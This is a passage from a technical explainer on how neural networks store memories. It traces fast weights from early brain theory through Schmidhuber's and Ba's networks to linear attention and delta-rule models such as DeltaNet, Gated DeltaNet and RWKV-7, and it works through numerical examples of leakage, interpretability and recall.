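The researchers also checked that applying the rules reproduced the classifier's decisions exactly. This is better evidence of faithfulness than an expert's approval, and the breast cancer study has no comparable check. But reproducing the decisions tests only the last step. The rule doesn't show whether the embedding network gave two patches similar embeddings because of their tissue, their colour or the lighting. An ART network that received embeddings could show its prototypes in the same way, but the same question would remain.

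### Using the categories to find faults

Explanations can also help engineers diagnose faults in a network. Cairns and colleagues tried this with networks they had trained further on images altered to cause mistakes. In a network for a smaller set of digits, they could see from the weights, but not from the accuracy figures alone, that categories for different digits had begun to overlap more. The smallest separation between these categories, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.036 to 0.008.

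The diagnosis didn't lead to a better network, though. The researchers added a rule that creates a new category whenever extending an old one would cause too much overlap. At strict settings, the rule blocked every extension, so the result was no better than adding a new category each time. At looser settings, the network became much easier to fool.

They also found that the additional training made the match score, the number that the network compares with the vigilance, a misleading guide to whether a prediction was right. In the original network, altered images tended to have lower matches than normal ones, and the score distinguished them with an AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the additional training, altered images had the higher matches on average, and the AUC fell to 0.38. The score still measured exactly how well an input fitted its category, but a high match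 could no longer be read as a sign of confidence.

### Is deep learning really so different?

Grossberg presents ART as an alternative to deep learning, whose predictions he considers unexplainable. He writes that deep learning does not represent the fast information processing in brains. In his view, it also cannot pay attention to information that matters in one environment but not in another, and it keeps no trace of past experience except in its weights. The networks he describes are typically feedforward and learn by backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change.

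This fits a simple feedforward image classifier fairly well. After training, it carries nothing over from one image to the next, and it has no learned expectation that feeds back to suppress unexpected features. Its activations are still fast activity in the ordinary sense.

The contrast is wrong as a description of deep learning in general. A recurrent network keeps a trace of past experience in its state, outside the weights. A transformer also calculates new attention weights for every text, so the same word can matter a great deal in one text and hardly at all in another. In the word-pair task described earlier, the question determined which pair received most of the attention. Engineers train both kinds of network with backpropagation, and the transformer was introduced three years before Grossberg published his article in 2020. A transformer can attend selectively, although whether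 its attention weights explain its outputs is a separate question.

A standard transformer has no equivalent of ART's top-down matching, which can reject a category and restart the search. Matching also switches off unexpected features, whereas a transformer's softmax only reduces the weight of an irrelevant token. An ART network changes a category's weights only after an acceptable match or when it starts a new category, while backpropagation changes a transformer's weights to reduce an error.

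Most of the 17 differences that Grossberg listed in 1988 concern learning of this kind, not whether a person can understand the result. They matter somewhat for explanation, because a rule is of little use if later learning changes the category behind it. But most language models also avoid such changes, because their slow weights stay fixed once they are in use. The two kinds of learning are also not sharply separated. The 2019 survey describes FasBack, a descendant of fuzzy ARTMAP that learns first by matching and then by reducing its errors, and cites a conjecture that there is no need to choose between the two methods.

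### What makes the rules readable

Other members of the ART family show that separating fast activity from slow weights isn't enough to produce readable rules. Distributed ART networks let several categories respond to an input and divide the learning among them according to their activity. Carpenter (1996) notes that these networks become equivalent to fuzzy ART when only one category is allowed to win. They therefore have the same two kinds of memory as fuzzy ART, but a user who wants to explain a prediction has to consider several categories and how much each contributed. Of the 23 ART classifiers the survey compares, 11 combine categories to make predictions.

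Downs and colleagues also say that the winner-take-all choice makes rule extraction easier, but that it is a simplification rather than an essential part of the theory. The boxes also make extraction easier without being essential. Some ART networks instead use spheres, ellipsoids or bell-shaped Gaussian distributions, which don't translate into a separate range for each feature. Conversely, the classifier for images of the digestive tract produces short rules without using ART's matching process.

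A user still needs the fast activity to see which category won for a particular patient, but every neural network has fast activity. In the breast cancer networks, a person can interpret the activations because a pathologist named the ten input features and only one category is active at a time.

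## How does a network write and read memories in fast weights?

Adaptive resonance networks hold recent information in the activity of their units and use their weights for lasting knowledge. A fast-weight network also keeps recent information in its weights. The idea began in brain theory as a possible explanation of how a brain records which of the things it currently perceives belong together.

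### Temporary links between active cells

Suppose a brain had one cell for each colour and one for each shape. A red square and a blue circle would activate the cells for red, blue, square and circle. A blue square and a red circle would activate the same four, so knowing which cells were active wouldn't be enough to tell the two scenes apart. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) attributed the difficulties of conventional brain theory to its lack of a way to express relations between active cells. He proposed that synapses switch rapidly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, depending on how well the timing of the cells' signals agrees. If the cells for red and square signal in step, the connections between them conduct, while those between red and circle don't.

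Jerome Feldman's 1982 paper *Dynamic Connections in Neural Networks* deals with a practical obstacle, which is that most pairs of cells have no direct connection to switch on. Feldman calculated how often random wiring would supply an indirect path instead. In the formula as Feldman (1983) corrected it in an erratum, the probability that two units have no path between them is

$$P=(1-F)^{B^K}$$

where B is the number of outgoing connections per unit, F is B divided by the number of units in a layer, and K is the number of layers in between. Feldman, Ballard and colleagues (1985), in *Rochester Connectionist Papers*, apply it to units with 1,000 connections each. In layers of a million units, two units lack a direct link 99.9% of the time. With one layer in between they lack a path about 37% of the time, and with two layers practically never. A temporary link can therefore run through intermediate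 units, which respond differently to signals from one end of the link and signals from both.

### Two weights on every connection

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave each connection a slow weight for long-term knowledge and a fast weight that decays towards zero. The connection's strength is their sum. If later learning has moved a slow weight from 0.5 to 0.3, a fast weight of 0.2 temporarily restores the old strength. Once the fast weight has decayed, the connection returns to 0.3 and the newer knowledge is intact.

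Hinton and Plaut tested this in a network with 10 input units, 100 units in the middle and 10 output units. First they taught it 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary patterns, going through the set 1,300 times. Then they trained it on five new pairings, which interfered with the old ones. Finally, they retrained it on some of the old pairings. In the early rounds of retraining, the other old pairings improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when they retrained the network on only ten of the 100.

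Hinton and Plaut compare this to correcting blurred photographs. Once a photographer works out from one picture how the camera is out of focus, the same correction works for every other picture from that camera. In the network, each pairing depends on many connections, so retraining on a few pairings pushes all the weights back towards their old values. For a simpler network without middle units, they calculated that retraining on 50 of 100 pairings should at first improve the other 50 by about 94% as much as the retrained ones. The effect fades as retraining goes on. The effect doesn't require fast weights, but relearning in the slow weights would interfere permanently with the newer pairings.

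The pairings share connections, so a change made for one pairing affects the others. This sharing makes the correction possible, but it also makes the memory hard to inspect.

Hinton and Plaut's fast weights learn from errors in the same way as the slow ones, so the network can't store anything until it is given the correct output. That output usually isn't available when the network is halfway through a sentence. Irie and Gershman point out that none of these early proposals included a way for a network to learn how to change its fast weights.

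### One network programs another

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, split the system into two networks. At each step, the fast network computes the output with its current weights, and the slow network then computes changes to those weights. Training traces errors in the output back through the fast weights to the slow network and adjusts only the slow network's weights, so the slow network learns what to store and when.

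In the first experiment, the input at each step was one of three events, A, B or C, chosen at random. The output had to be 1 at the first B after an A and 0 at all other times. Any number of steps could pass between the A and the B, and neither network carried activity over from one step to the next, so the system could remember the A only in its fast weights. Each of these changed according to

$$w(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,(w(t-1)+\Delta w(t)-0.5)}}$$

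where Δw is the change computed by the slow network. If Δw is 0, a weight of 0.99 stays at about 0.99 and a weight of 0.01 stays at about 0.01, so the weight can hold either value for as long as necessary. A Δw of 1 switches it from low to high, and a Δw of −1 switches it back.

The system can solve the task with only one of these weights, the one from B's input unit. The slow network raises this weight whenever A occurs and lowers it whenever B occurs. When B arrives, the fast network multiplies an input of 1 by the weight, and the output is close to 1 if A has occurred since the last B. Schmidhuber describes B's input unit as the address of a variable that records whether A has occurred since the last B. The system learned the task within 300 steps.

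In the second experiment, the system had to remember where a driver had parked. It briefly received the name of one of three parking slots, then irrelevant random inputs for a period. When a unit called WHERE-IS-MY-CAR? became active, the fast network had to activate the unit for the right slot. The system learned this within 6,000 steps by forming a strong temporary connection from the question unit to the slot unit.

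Anyone could read these two memories. A strong weight from WHERE-IS-MY-CAR? to slot 2 means the car is in slot 2. This works because people had named the units, as with the breast cancer networks, and because the memory holds only one fact at a time.

The slow network in these experiments had one output unit for every fast weight. This becomes impractical for larger networks, since a fast network with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 weights. Schmidhuber also proposed a scheme in which the slow network produces one number for each input and output unit of the fast network, or 128 in all. The change to a connection is the product of the numbers at its two ends. With this scheme, the system took up to 800 steps to learn the A-and-B task. Schmidhuber reports no result for the parking task. The first evidence for the scheme therefore came from a network with three fast weights, too few for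 the scheme to reduce the number of outputs the slow network needs. The 1992 journal article *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* presents the two-network design as an alternative to recurrent networks and suggests that a single weight may store what would otherwise take a whole unit.

### Adding one pair at a time

The cheaper scheme is the one that current models use. Researchers now call the two lists of numbers the key and the value. In the basic version that Irie and Gershman describe, the network simply adds each change to the fast matrix, without the function that kept Schmidhuber's weights between 0 and 1:

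$$W_t=W_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top,\qquad y_t=W_t\,q_t$$

The matrix W starts at zero. The slow weights compute the key $k_t$, the value $v_t$ and the query $q_t$ from the current input, exactly as in a transformer. The term $v_t k_t^\top$ is the outer product of value and key, a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the value times the j-th number of the key. A connection therefore gains most when both of its ends are strongly active, which resembles the learning rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for the brain in 1949. (Many models first pass the keys and queries through a simple function φ, which the examples here mostly leave out.)

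Suppose the network stores two pairs. The first has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 0), and the second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 1). Their outer products add up to

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

To read the memory with the first key, the network multiplies each row by (1, 0) and adds the products, which gives (2, 0.6). The stored value was (2, 0), so the 0.6 is leakage from the second pair. Reading with the second key gives (1.2, 1) instead of (0, 1), so the leakage of 1.2 is larger than the stored 1.

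Leakage depends on how similar the keys are. The dot product of these two keys is 0.6, so reading with either one also returns 0.6 times the other's value. If the second key had been (0, 1), the dot product would have been 0 and both reads would have been exact. But if each key has d numbers, at most d keys can all be at right angles to each other. With 64 numbers per key, at least two of any 65 keys must overlap. Current models reduce the leakage with methods such as the delta rule and gates.

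The example is tidier than a real memory because each value has only one nonzero number, so each pair gets its own row. If the values were (2, 1) and (1, 1), the matrix would have rows (2.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8). The 2.6 is the sum of 2 from the first pair and 0.6 from the second, but the cell stores only the total. Storing many items as a sum in the same cells is called superposition. Ba and colleagues describe it as a main focus of neural network research in the 1970s and early 1980s, when associative memories reconstructed past patterns from shared weights when needed instead of keeping copies.

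### A matrix that attends to the past

Ba and colleagues added a memory of this kind to a recurrent network in 2016. The network's state vector h serves as both key and value, and the memory decays at every step:

$$A(t)=\lambda A(t-1)+\eta\,h(t)\,h(t)^\top$$

They usually set the decay rate λ to 0.95 and the learning rate η to 0.5. To compute the next state, the network first combines the new input and the old state through its slow weights. It then multiplies the result by A, adds what comes back and recomputes the state, sometimes for several rounds. If the memory starts at zero, this multiplication comes to

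$$A(t)\,h=\eta\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-\tau}\,h(\tau)\,\bigl[h(\tau)\cdot h\bigr]$$

The network thus retrieves each past state in proportion to its similarity to the current state and its recency. At equal similarity, a state from ten steps ago counts 60% as much as one just stored, and a state from 50 steps ago counts 8% as much. Each further round moves the current state closer to the past states that best match it, so retrieval becomes more selective. Ba and colleagues call this "a kind of attention to the recent past".

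The network was tested on strings of letters and digits such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the right answer is 9, the digit after the first c. The table shows how often three kinds of network gave a wrong answer. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information.

| Units in the recurrent layer | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Recurrent network with fast weights |
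|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62.1% | 60.8% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 60.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

Fast weights greatly helped the smallest network but barely helped the one with 100 units, whose activations could hold the whole string. Their advantage also shrank with network size when the networks viewed handwritten digits as a series of 24 small patches. With 50 units, the error was 7.2% for fast weights and 12% for the LSTM. With 200 units, it was 0.85% and 1.1%. In recognizing facial expressions, fast weights reached 86.3% accuracy and the LSTM 81.3%, though a convolutional network, which processes all the patches at once, reached 88.2%.

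These experiments are good evidence that a small network can use fast weights to store more. They didn't test whether the similarities in the equation explain the network's answers.

Ba and colleagues also found it more efficient not to compute the matrix A when a sequence had fewer steps than the state had units. Instead, they stored the past states and compared the current state with each of them, which gives the same result by the equation above. This also let them train on many sequences at once, because they no longer needed a separate matrix for each sequence.

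### Attention without the softmax

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that the same equivalence connects the fast-weight networks of the early 1990s to transformers. A transformer's attention output is a weighted sum of the values in its cache. Without the softmax, the weight of each value is just the dot product of its key with the query. Since every term then contains the same query, it can move outside the sum:

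$$y_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}v_\tau\,(k_\tau^\top q_t)=\Bigl(\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}v_\tau k_\tau^\top\Bigr)q_t=W_t\,q_t$$

The sum on the left requires every key and value in the cache. The bracket on the right is the fast-weight matrix, which the network can build one outer product at a time. In the example with two pairs, the query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the first key and 0.6 with the second. The left-hand form therefore gives 1 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (2, 0.6), the same result as the matrix.

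According to Irie and Gershman, the algebra is the same as in a 1964 derivation that relates the perceptron, an early neural network, to methods that compare a new input with stored examples.

The equivalence matters to engineers mainly because a fast-weight network needs less computation for long texts. At the 1,000th token, a transformer compares the query with 1,000 keys, while a fast-weight network does the same amount of computation as at the first token. Total computation therefore grows with the square of the text's length in a transformer and in proportion to its length in a fast-weight network, which is why researchers call the fast-weight network a linear transformer and its method linear attention.

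Engineers often use both forms together in training. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (Irie, Yau and Gershman, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which divides the text into chunks. Within a chunk, the program compares queries with individual keys, which suits parallel hardware. For earlier chunks, it reads from the matrix.

Some versions of linear attention also rescale the weights to add up to 1, as the softmax does. This requires φ to make the keys and queries positive, and the network to keep a running total of the keys. In the example, which leaves out φ because none of the numbers is negative, the rescaled weights are 0.625 and 0.375. More recent models usually skip the rescaling, so their weights can have any total. If φ allows negative numbers, an earlier token can also have a negative weight, which subtracts a multiple of its value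 from the output.

### One output, two descriptions

Because of the regrouping, the output of a linear-attention layer can be correctly described either as a weighted sum over past tokens, with one coefficient for each, or as a single read from a matrix in which the tokens are no longer separate. The weighted sum looks much more like an explanation, but it requires the individual keys and values, which the network doesn't keep.

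No one can work them out from the matrix either, because different histories can produce the same matrix. The left column below shows the earlier example.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | key (1, 0), value (2, 0) | key (1, 0), value (2, 0.6) |
| Second pair | key (0.6, 0.8), value (0, 1) | key (0, 1), value (0, 0.8) |
| Resulting matrix | rows (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | rows (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) |
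| Result of reading with (1, 0) | (2, 0.6) | (2, 0.6) |
| Share from the first pair | (2, 0) | (2, 0.6) |
| Share from the second pair | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0) |

From this point on, the layer will respond to any query in exactly the same way after either history. Yet the right account of where the output came from is different. In history 1, the 0.6 leaked from the second pair, while in history 2 it was part of the first pair's value and the second pair contributed nothing. Even the order of the pairs is lost, since a sum is the same in any order. (With decay, as in the network of Ba and colleagues, the order does affect the matrix.)

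A researcher can still explain the output by recording every key and value as the network computes them and using the record to calculate each token's coefficient. The explanation then comes from the record and not from the memory itself. In a transformer, by contrast, the cache is already such a record, and in fuzzy ARTMAP the user can read a category's range for each feature from the stored weights.

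### What the softmax adds

The regrouping works only because the weights are plain dot products. A softmax applies an exponential function to each score, and no matrix of fixed size can reproduce the result exactly. Irie and Gershman explain that researchers have approximated the softmax by expanding the keys and queries with random features, but the approximation becomes exact only with infinitely many features and performs poorly in practice.

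In return, the softmax can be much more selective. Suppose the network makes the query ten times as large, at (10, 0). In history 1, the scores of the two keys rise from 1 and 0.6 to 10 and 6. Linear attention returns (20, 6), ten times the old result with the same proportion of leakage. Without the division by √d, the softmax gives the first pair a weight of 0.982 and the second 0.018. The output is about (1.96, 0.02), very close to the stored value of (2, 0).

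A softmax doesn't guarantee a clean read. With the original query of (1, 0), the softmax weights would have been only 0.60 and 0.40. But the slow weights can learn to produce larger queries and keys when the network needs a clean read. In linear attention, making the query larger never changes the proportions between the weights.

The softmax also distinguishes the two histories, while the matrix returns the same answer for both. With the query (10, 0), the softmax retrieves about (2, 0) after the first history and about (2, 0.6) after the second, matching what the network stored under that key each time.

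A cache thus keeps items apart in two ways. It stores each key and value in its own place, and the softmax lets the network pick out one item with little interference from the rest. Separate storage alone doesn't prevent interference. Irie and Gershman stress that without a softmax, even a cache that grows forever is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size. Someone inspecting that cache could still look up token 500, but the network's output would contain the same interference as it would with the matrix.

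Irie and colleagues rate the cache high and the fast-weight matrix low for retrieval precision, but the matrix can process a text of any length, and some versions can do computations that the cache can't. They built three designs that combine the two. In one, the cache holds only the most recent tokens, and when a token drops out, the network writes its key and value into the matrix. The layer reads from both memories and adds the results. Attention weights therefore cover only the recent tokens, because the older ones are merged in the matrix.

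They preferred another design, in which every token goes into both the cache and the matrix at once, because the computations that only the matrix can do may depend on the latest inputs. This makes the attention weights harder to interpret, since they show a token's effect through the cache but not its effect through the matrix.

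## How do current models correct, forget and overload their fast weights?

A fast-weight memory that only adds new values never removes old ones. In the example with two pairs, reading with the second key returned (1.2, 1) instead of (0, 1) because the result included part of the first value. The problem is worse when a text revises a fact. If a key is stored with the value 2 and later with 5, the additive rule returns 7 instead of 5. Current models correct the value already stored for a key, let old content fade, or do both.

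### Writing only the correction

The delta rule starts each write with a read. The network looks up what the matrix returns for the new key, subtracts that from the new value and writes only the difference:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The write strength $\beta_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the slow weights compute from the current token. The rule dates from 1960, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber applied it to linear attention in 2021, in a model now called DeltaNet.

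In the example, the matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) after the first pair. The second key, (0.6, 0.8), returns (1.2, 0), but its value is (0, 1), so the correction is (−1.2, 1). With a write strength of 1, the new matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.72&-0.96\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.28&-0.96\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The second key now returns (0, 1) exactly. The first key returns (1.28, 0.6), which is further from its stored value of (2, 0) than the (2, 0.6) it returned under the additive rule. Because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6, correcting one read shifts the other by 0.6 times the correction. Revising a fact under the same key has no such side effect, and the key paired first with 2 and then with 5 returns 5.

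The first pair was damaged even though the matrix had room for both. A matrix with rows (2, −1.5) and (0, 1.25) would return both values exactly, and the network would approach it by repeatedly writing the two pairs in turn. But a language model normally goes through its text only once, so its matrix tends to return the most recent pair more accurately than earlier ones.

A write strength of 1 replaces the old value exactly only because the key has length 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that for keys of other lengths, the strength has to be 1 divided by the key's squared length.

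### Letting old content fade

The delta rule changes only what the current key returns. When a text moves to a new topic, much of the matrix may be out of date. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeltaNet cannot clear the whole matrix at once.

Decay shrinks the whole matrix before each write, so stored items gradually fade. RetNet multiplies the matrix by a fixed λ below 1, as the network of Ba and colleagues did, so every item fades at the same rate, however important it is. Mamba-2 computes λ from the current token, which makes λ a gate. The network can learn to keep λ near 1 while the content matters and to lower it when the topic changes.

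Gated DeltaNet combines this gate with the delta rule. The table shows what each method returns in the example after the network has written both pairs.

| Method for the second write | First key returns (stored value: (2, 0)) | Second key returns (stored value: (0, 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | (2, 0.6) | (1.2, 1) |
| Decay of 0.5, then addition | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Delta rule, strength 0.5 | (1.64, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.5) |
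| Delta rule, strength 1 | (1.28, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Decay of 0.5, then delta rule, strength 1 | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

With a strength of 0.5, the delta rule preserves more of the first pair but stores the second only halfway, because one number controls both how much old content the network erases and how much new content it writes. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, see this as a needless restriction and give their model separate gates for erasing and writing. The model could then write the second value in full and erase nothing if the first pair still mattered.

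### The update rules side by side

In the next table, $W$ is the old matrix, and the model computes every other symbol from the current token except RetNet's λ, which is fixed. $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a separate decay rate for each number in the key, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The table gives RWKV-7's rule as it appears in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026). This rule has a removal key κ, which can differ from the key it writes under, and a vector $a$ that sets how much to remove. In Gated DeltaNet-2, $e$ is the erase gate and $g$ is the write gate.

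| Model | New matrix | What happens to old content |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | $\lambda W+v\,k^\top$ | all of it fades at a fixed rate |
| Mamba-2 | $\lambda_t W+v\,k^\top$ | all of it fades at a rate that depends on the token |
| DeltaNet | $W+\beta(v-Wk)\,k^\top$ | the network corrects what the current key returns |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\lambda_t W+\beta(v-\lambda_t Wk)\,k^\top$ | all of it fades, then the network corrects what the key returns |
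| RWKV-7 | $WD-W(a\odot\kappa)\,\kappa^\top+v\,k^\top$ | it fades at several rates, and the removal key selects what to erase |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $WD+\beta(v-WDk)\,k^\top$ | as in Gated DeltaNet, but with several rates of decay |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | $WD+\bigl(g\odot v-WD(e\odot k)\bigr)k^\top$ | as in Kimi Delta Attention, but with separate gates for erasing and writing |

More gates don't always help. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 did better overall than Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and a newer Mamba. Cerruti and colleagues compared several of the same designs at 350 million weights and 15 billion tokens, and Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest loss. The ranking may depend on model size and training details.

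### The loss behind each rule

Engineers train slow weights by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce a number called the loss. Irie and Gershman show that many fast-weight updates are also single steps of gradient descent, on a small loss that concerns only the current token. For the delta rule, the loss is half the squared distance between the new value and what the key returns:

$$\mathcal{L}(W)=\tfrac12\,\lVert v_t-Wk_t\rVert^2$$

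In the example, the loss before the second write is ½(1.2² + 1²) = 1.22. After a step of strength 1 it is 0.

The additive rule instead reduces $-v_t^\top W k_t$, which has no minimum and keeps falling as the key returns more of the value. Writing the same pair twice therefore doubles what the key returns. Under the delta rule with strength 1, the second write would change nothing.

Decay corresponds to a penalty on large weights. RetNet and Mamba-2 reduce the additive loss plus (1 − λ)/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Gated DeltaNet has a similar penalty alongside a squared error:

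$$\mathcal{L}(W)=\frac{1}{2\lambda_t}\lVert v_t-\lambda_t Wk_t\rVert^2+\frac{1-\lambda_t}{2\beta_t}\lVert W\rVert^2$$

RWKV-7 fits this pattern if all the numbers in $a$ are equal. Its update is then a gradient step on the sum of the additive loss, a penalty on large weights and a penalty on whatever the memory returns for the removal key. If the numbers differ, the network reads old content with one vector and erases it along another, and the update is no longer a gradient step on any loss of this kind. The same is true of Gated DeltaNet-2 when its erase gate treats parts of the key differently. Hatamizadeh and colleagues derive their rule from an objective that keeps the new matrix close to the decayed old one while moving it in the direction of the correction. But that objective takes the correction as given, and any update can be written in this form, so it doesn't explain why the correction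 is a good one.

These losses help explain a single write, but they are less useful for explaining what the matrix contains after a thousand tokens, because each step reduces the loss for one token and may increase it for earlier ones, as it did for the first pair in the example.

### Memories that are small networks

A single matrix can only store a linear relation between keys and values. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTT*, describe a more general approach, test-time training, in which the memory is itself a small neural network. While the model processes a text, it trains this network to produce each value from its key:

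$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_W(k),v\bigr),\qquad y=f_W(q)$$

Here $f_W$ is the small network, $W$ stands for all its weights and η is the learning rate. The model reads the memory by running the small network on the query. If $f_W$ is a single matrix and the loss is the squared error, the update is exactly the delta rule. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) lists Titans and Atlas among the models whose memory is a multi-layer network.

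Under the delta rule, the matrix is still a sum with one term per token, but later writes alter the earlier terms, so the memory no longer splits into separate writes. It remains a sum because each update only multiplies the old matrix by known numbers and adds to the result. In the example, the top row (1.28, −0.96) is what remains of the first pair, and the bottom row is the second pair.

In a two-layer memory, the changes that different tokens make to the weights combine in the output. Suppose the memory multiplies the query by a weight $a$ and the result by a weight $b$, and both weights start at 0. One token adds 2 to $a$ and 3 to $b$, and another adds 1 to each, so $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 4. For a query of 1, the output is 12. The first token's changes alone would give 6, and the second's would give 1. The other 5 comes from combining each token's change to $a$ with the other's change to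 $b$, so it can't be attributed to either token alone. Real memories also have a nonlinear function between the layers, and the size of each gradient step depends on the weights left by earlier tokens.

Li and colleagues fitted a single matrix and a two-layer network to keys and values from a trained transformer. After one pass, the matrix could have the lower error, even though the two-layer network is more flexible. The network needed more passes to overtake the matrix, at least when it updated its weights often, and more than one pass is rarely practical in a language model.

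DeltaTTT trains two matrices, $A$ and $B$, each with its own delta rule. $A$ learns to produce the value from the key. The model passes the output of $A$ through a nonlinear function, and $B$ learns to produce the same value from the result. DeltaTTT's designers trained models of about half a billion weights on 92.5 billion tokens and tested whether each could find a single planted item in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Averaged over three versions of the test, DeltaTTT scored 50.5%, compared with 28.3% for an earlier design that trained its two layers jointly and 72.4% for full attention.

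Li and colleagues also report that the jointly trained memory improved to 37.9% when it computed every gradient from its initial weights, ignoring what it had already stored. They conclude that taking earlier writes into account can fail to help a nonlinear memory. Their detailed results make this less clear, because the improvement came entirely from the easiest version of the test, where the score rose from 45% to 91%. The memory that took earlier writes into account did better on the other two versions.

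DeltaTTT makes the contents of a two-layer memory only partly separable. $B$ is still a sum with one term per value, but the amount of each value in the output depends on $A$, which mixes information from all the tokens.

### How many keys fit in a matrix

Whatever the update rule, a matrix can't keep more keys fully separate than there are numbers in each key. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) stresses that decay and the delta rule only change how the network manages this space, not how much it has. It also notes that retrieval gets worse gradually beyond the limit, whereas a cache that holds only recent tokens keeps those exactly and loses the others completely.

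Interference can build up quickly in an additive memory. As a rough estimate, suppose the memory stores values of equal length under random 64-dimensional keys of length 1. Two such keys typically have a dot product of about 0.125 in size, so reading one value also adds or subtracts about an eighth of each other value. These leaks partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of other values. The leakage is about half the size of the value being read with 16 other values, about equal to it with 64, and about twice as large with 256. A trained network can reduce the leakage by learning better keys.

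Sieberling and colleagues enlarged the memory by storing each value under two keys. The fast weights form a three-dimensional block instead of a matrix, and a value comes back in full only if both of its keys match. In a small model with 16 numbers per key, each doubling of the second key's length roughly doubled the number of values the model could recall. When the second key also had 16 numbers, the model recalled about 16 times as many values as with a single key, using only 8% more slow weights.

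The gains were smaller in language models of about 380 million weights. A Gated DeltaNet averaged 26.2% on six recall tasks, compared with 41.6% for a transformer. One method of quadrupling the Gated DeltaNet's memory raised its average to 31.1%, which closed about a third of the gap. Other methods of quadrupling the memory reached at most 28.5%.

### Failures that look like a full memory

A model can recall poorly even when its memory isn't full. Boesch and Wee tested this with small models, most with about 29,000 slow weights and a memory of 1,024 numbers. In their first task, a model received a list of 8, 16 or 32 key-value pairs and then had to give the values for some of the keys. Nearly all the designs solved the task with eight pairs, and most got gradually worse as the list grew.

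They then changed one component at a time. A short convolution made the largest difference. It mixes each token with the three before it and uses no recurrent memory. The table shows the share of correct answers with 32 pairs.

| Model | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| RWKV-7 without its removal key | 0.39 | 0.96 |

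The removal key, which lets RWKV-7 erase selected content, made a large difference without the convolution but a small one with it. Comparing a Mamba-2 that has a convolution to a DeltaNet that lacks one would therefore mainly measure the effect of the convolution. Training also matters, since Gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 with a better learning rate, even without the convolution.

To check that the models were using the list, Boesch and Wee reshuffled which value went with which key. The models then almost never gave the original values, so their answers depended on the pairings in the prompt.

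Decay made no clear difference in this task. It seemed to reduce accuracy in early runs, but over 20 runs per model DeltaNet averaged 0.56 without decay and 0.52 with it, a difference well within chance. Bouhadjar and colleagues found that gates and rapid forgetting do help recall. The results may differ because their sequences contained irrelevant items that the models had to ignore, while almost everything in the list of pairs was worth keeping.

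Boesch and Wee's second task had only four pairs, followed by irrelevant tokens and then a question. Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 all scored about 2%, no better than guessing, while a model with ordinary attention answered every question correctly. The same designs could store far more than four pairs, so their memories weren't full. Scores were just as low for sequences of 64 tokens as for 256, so fading doesn't explain the failure either.

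Changing only the training solved the problem in many cases. When Boesch and Wee varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, 7 of 10 Gated DeltaNet models learned the task. When they kept the distance fixed and asked about several pairs per sequence, 1 of 10 did. For sequences of 512 tokens, they increased the distance only while the model kept answering well, and all six models learned the task. In a companion study of language models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, a similar method also worked in most runs, but the models still failed on tokens that this training hadn't covered.

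Boesch and Wee conclude that the untrained models let irrelevant tokens overwrite the pairs. That is plausible, but they inferred it from accuracy and didn't examine the matrices. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a series of controlled training experiments, explains that its own results have the same limitation, because accuracy alone can't show whether a linear model failed to store the information or failed to read it back. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the memory, as Zeng and colleagues did with the word pairs.

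### Larger memories that change only a few rows

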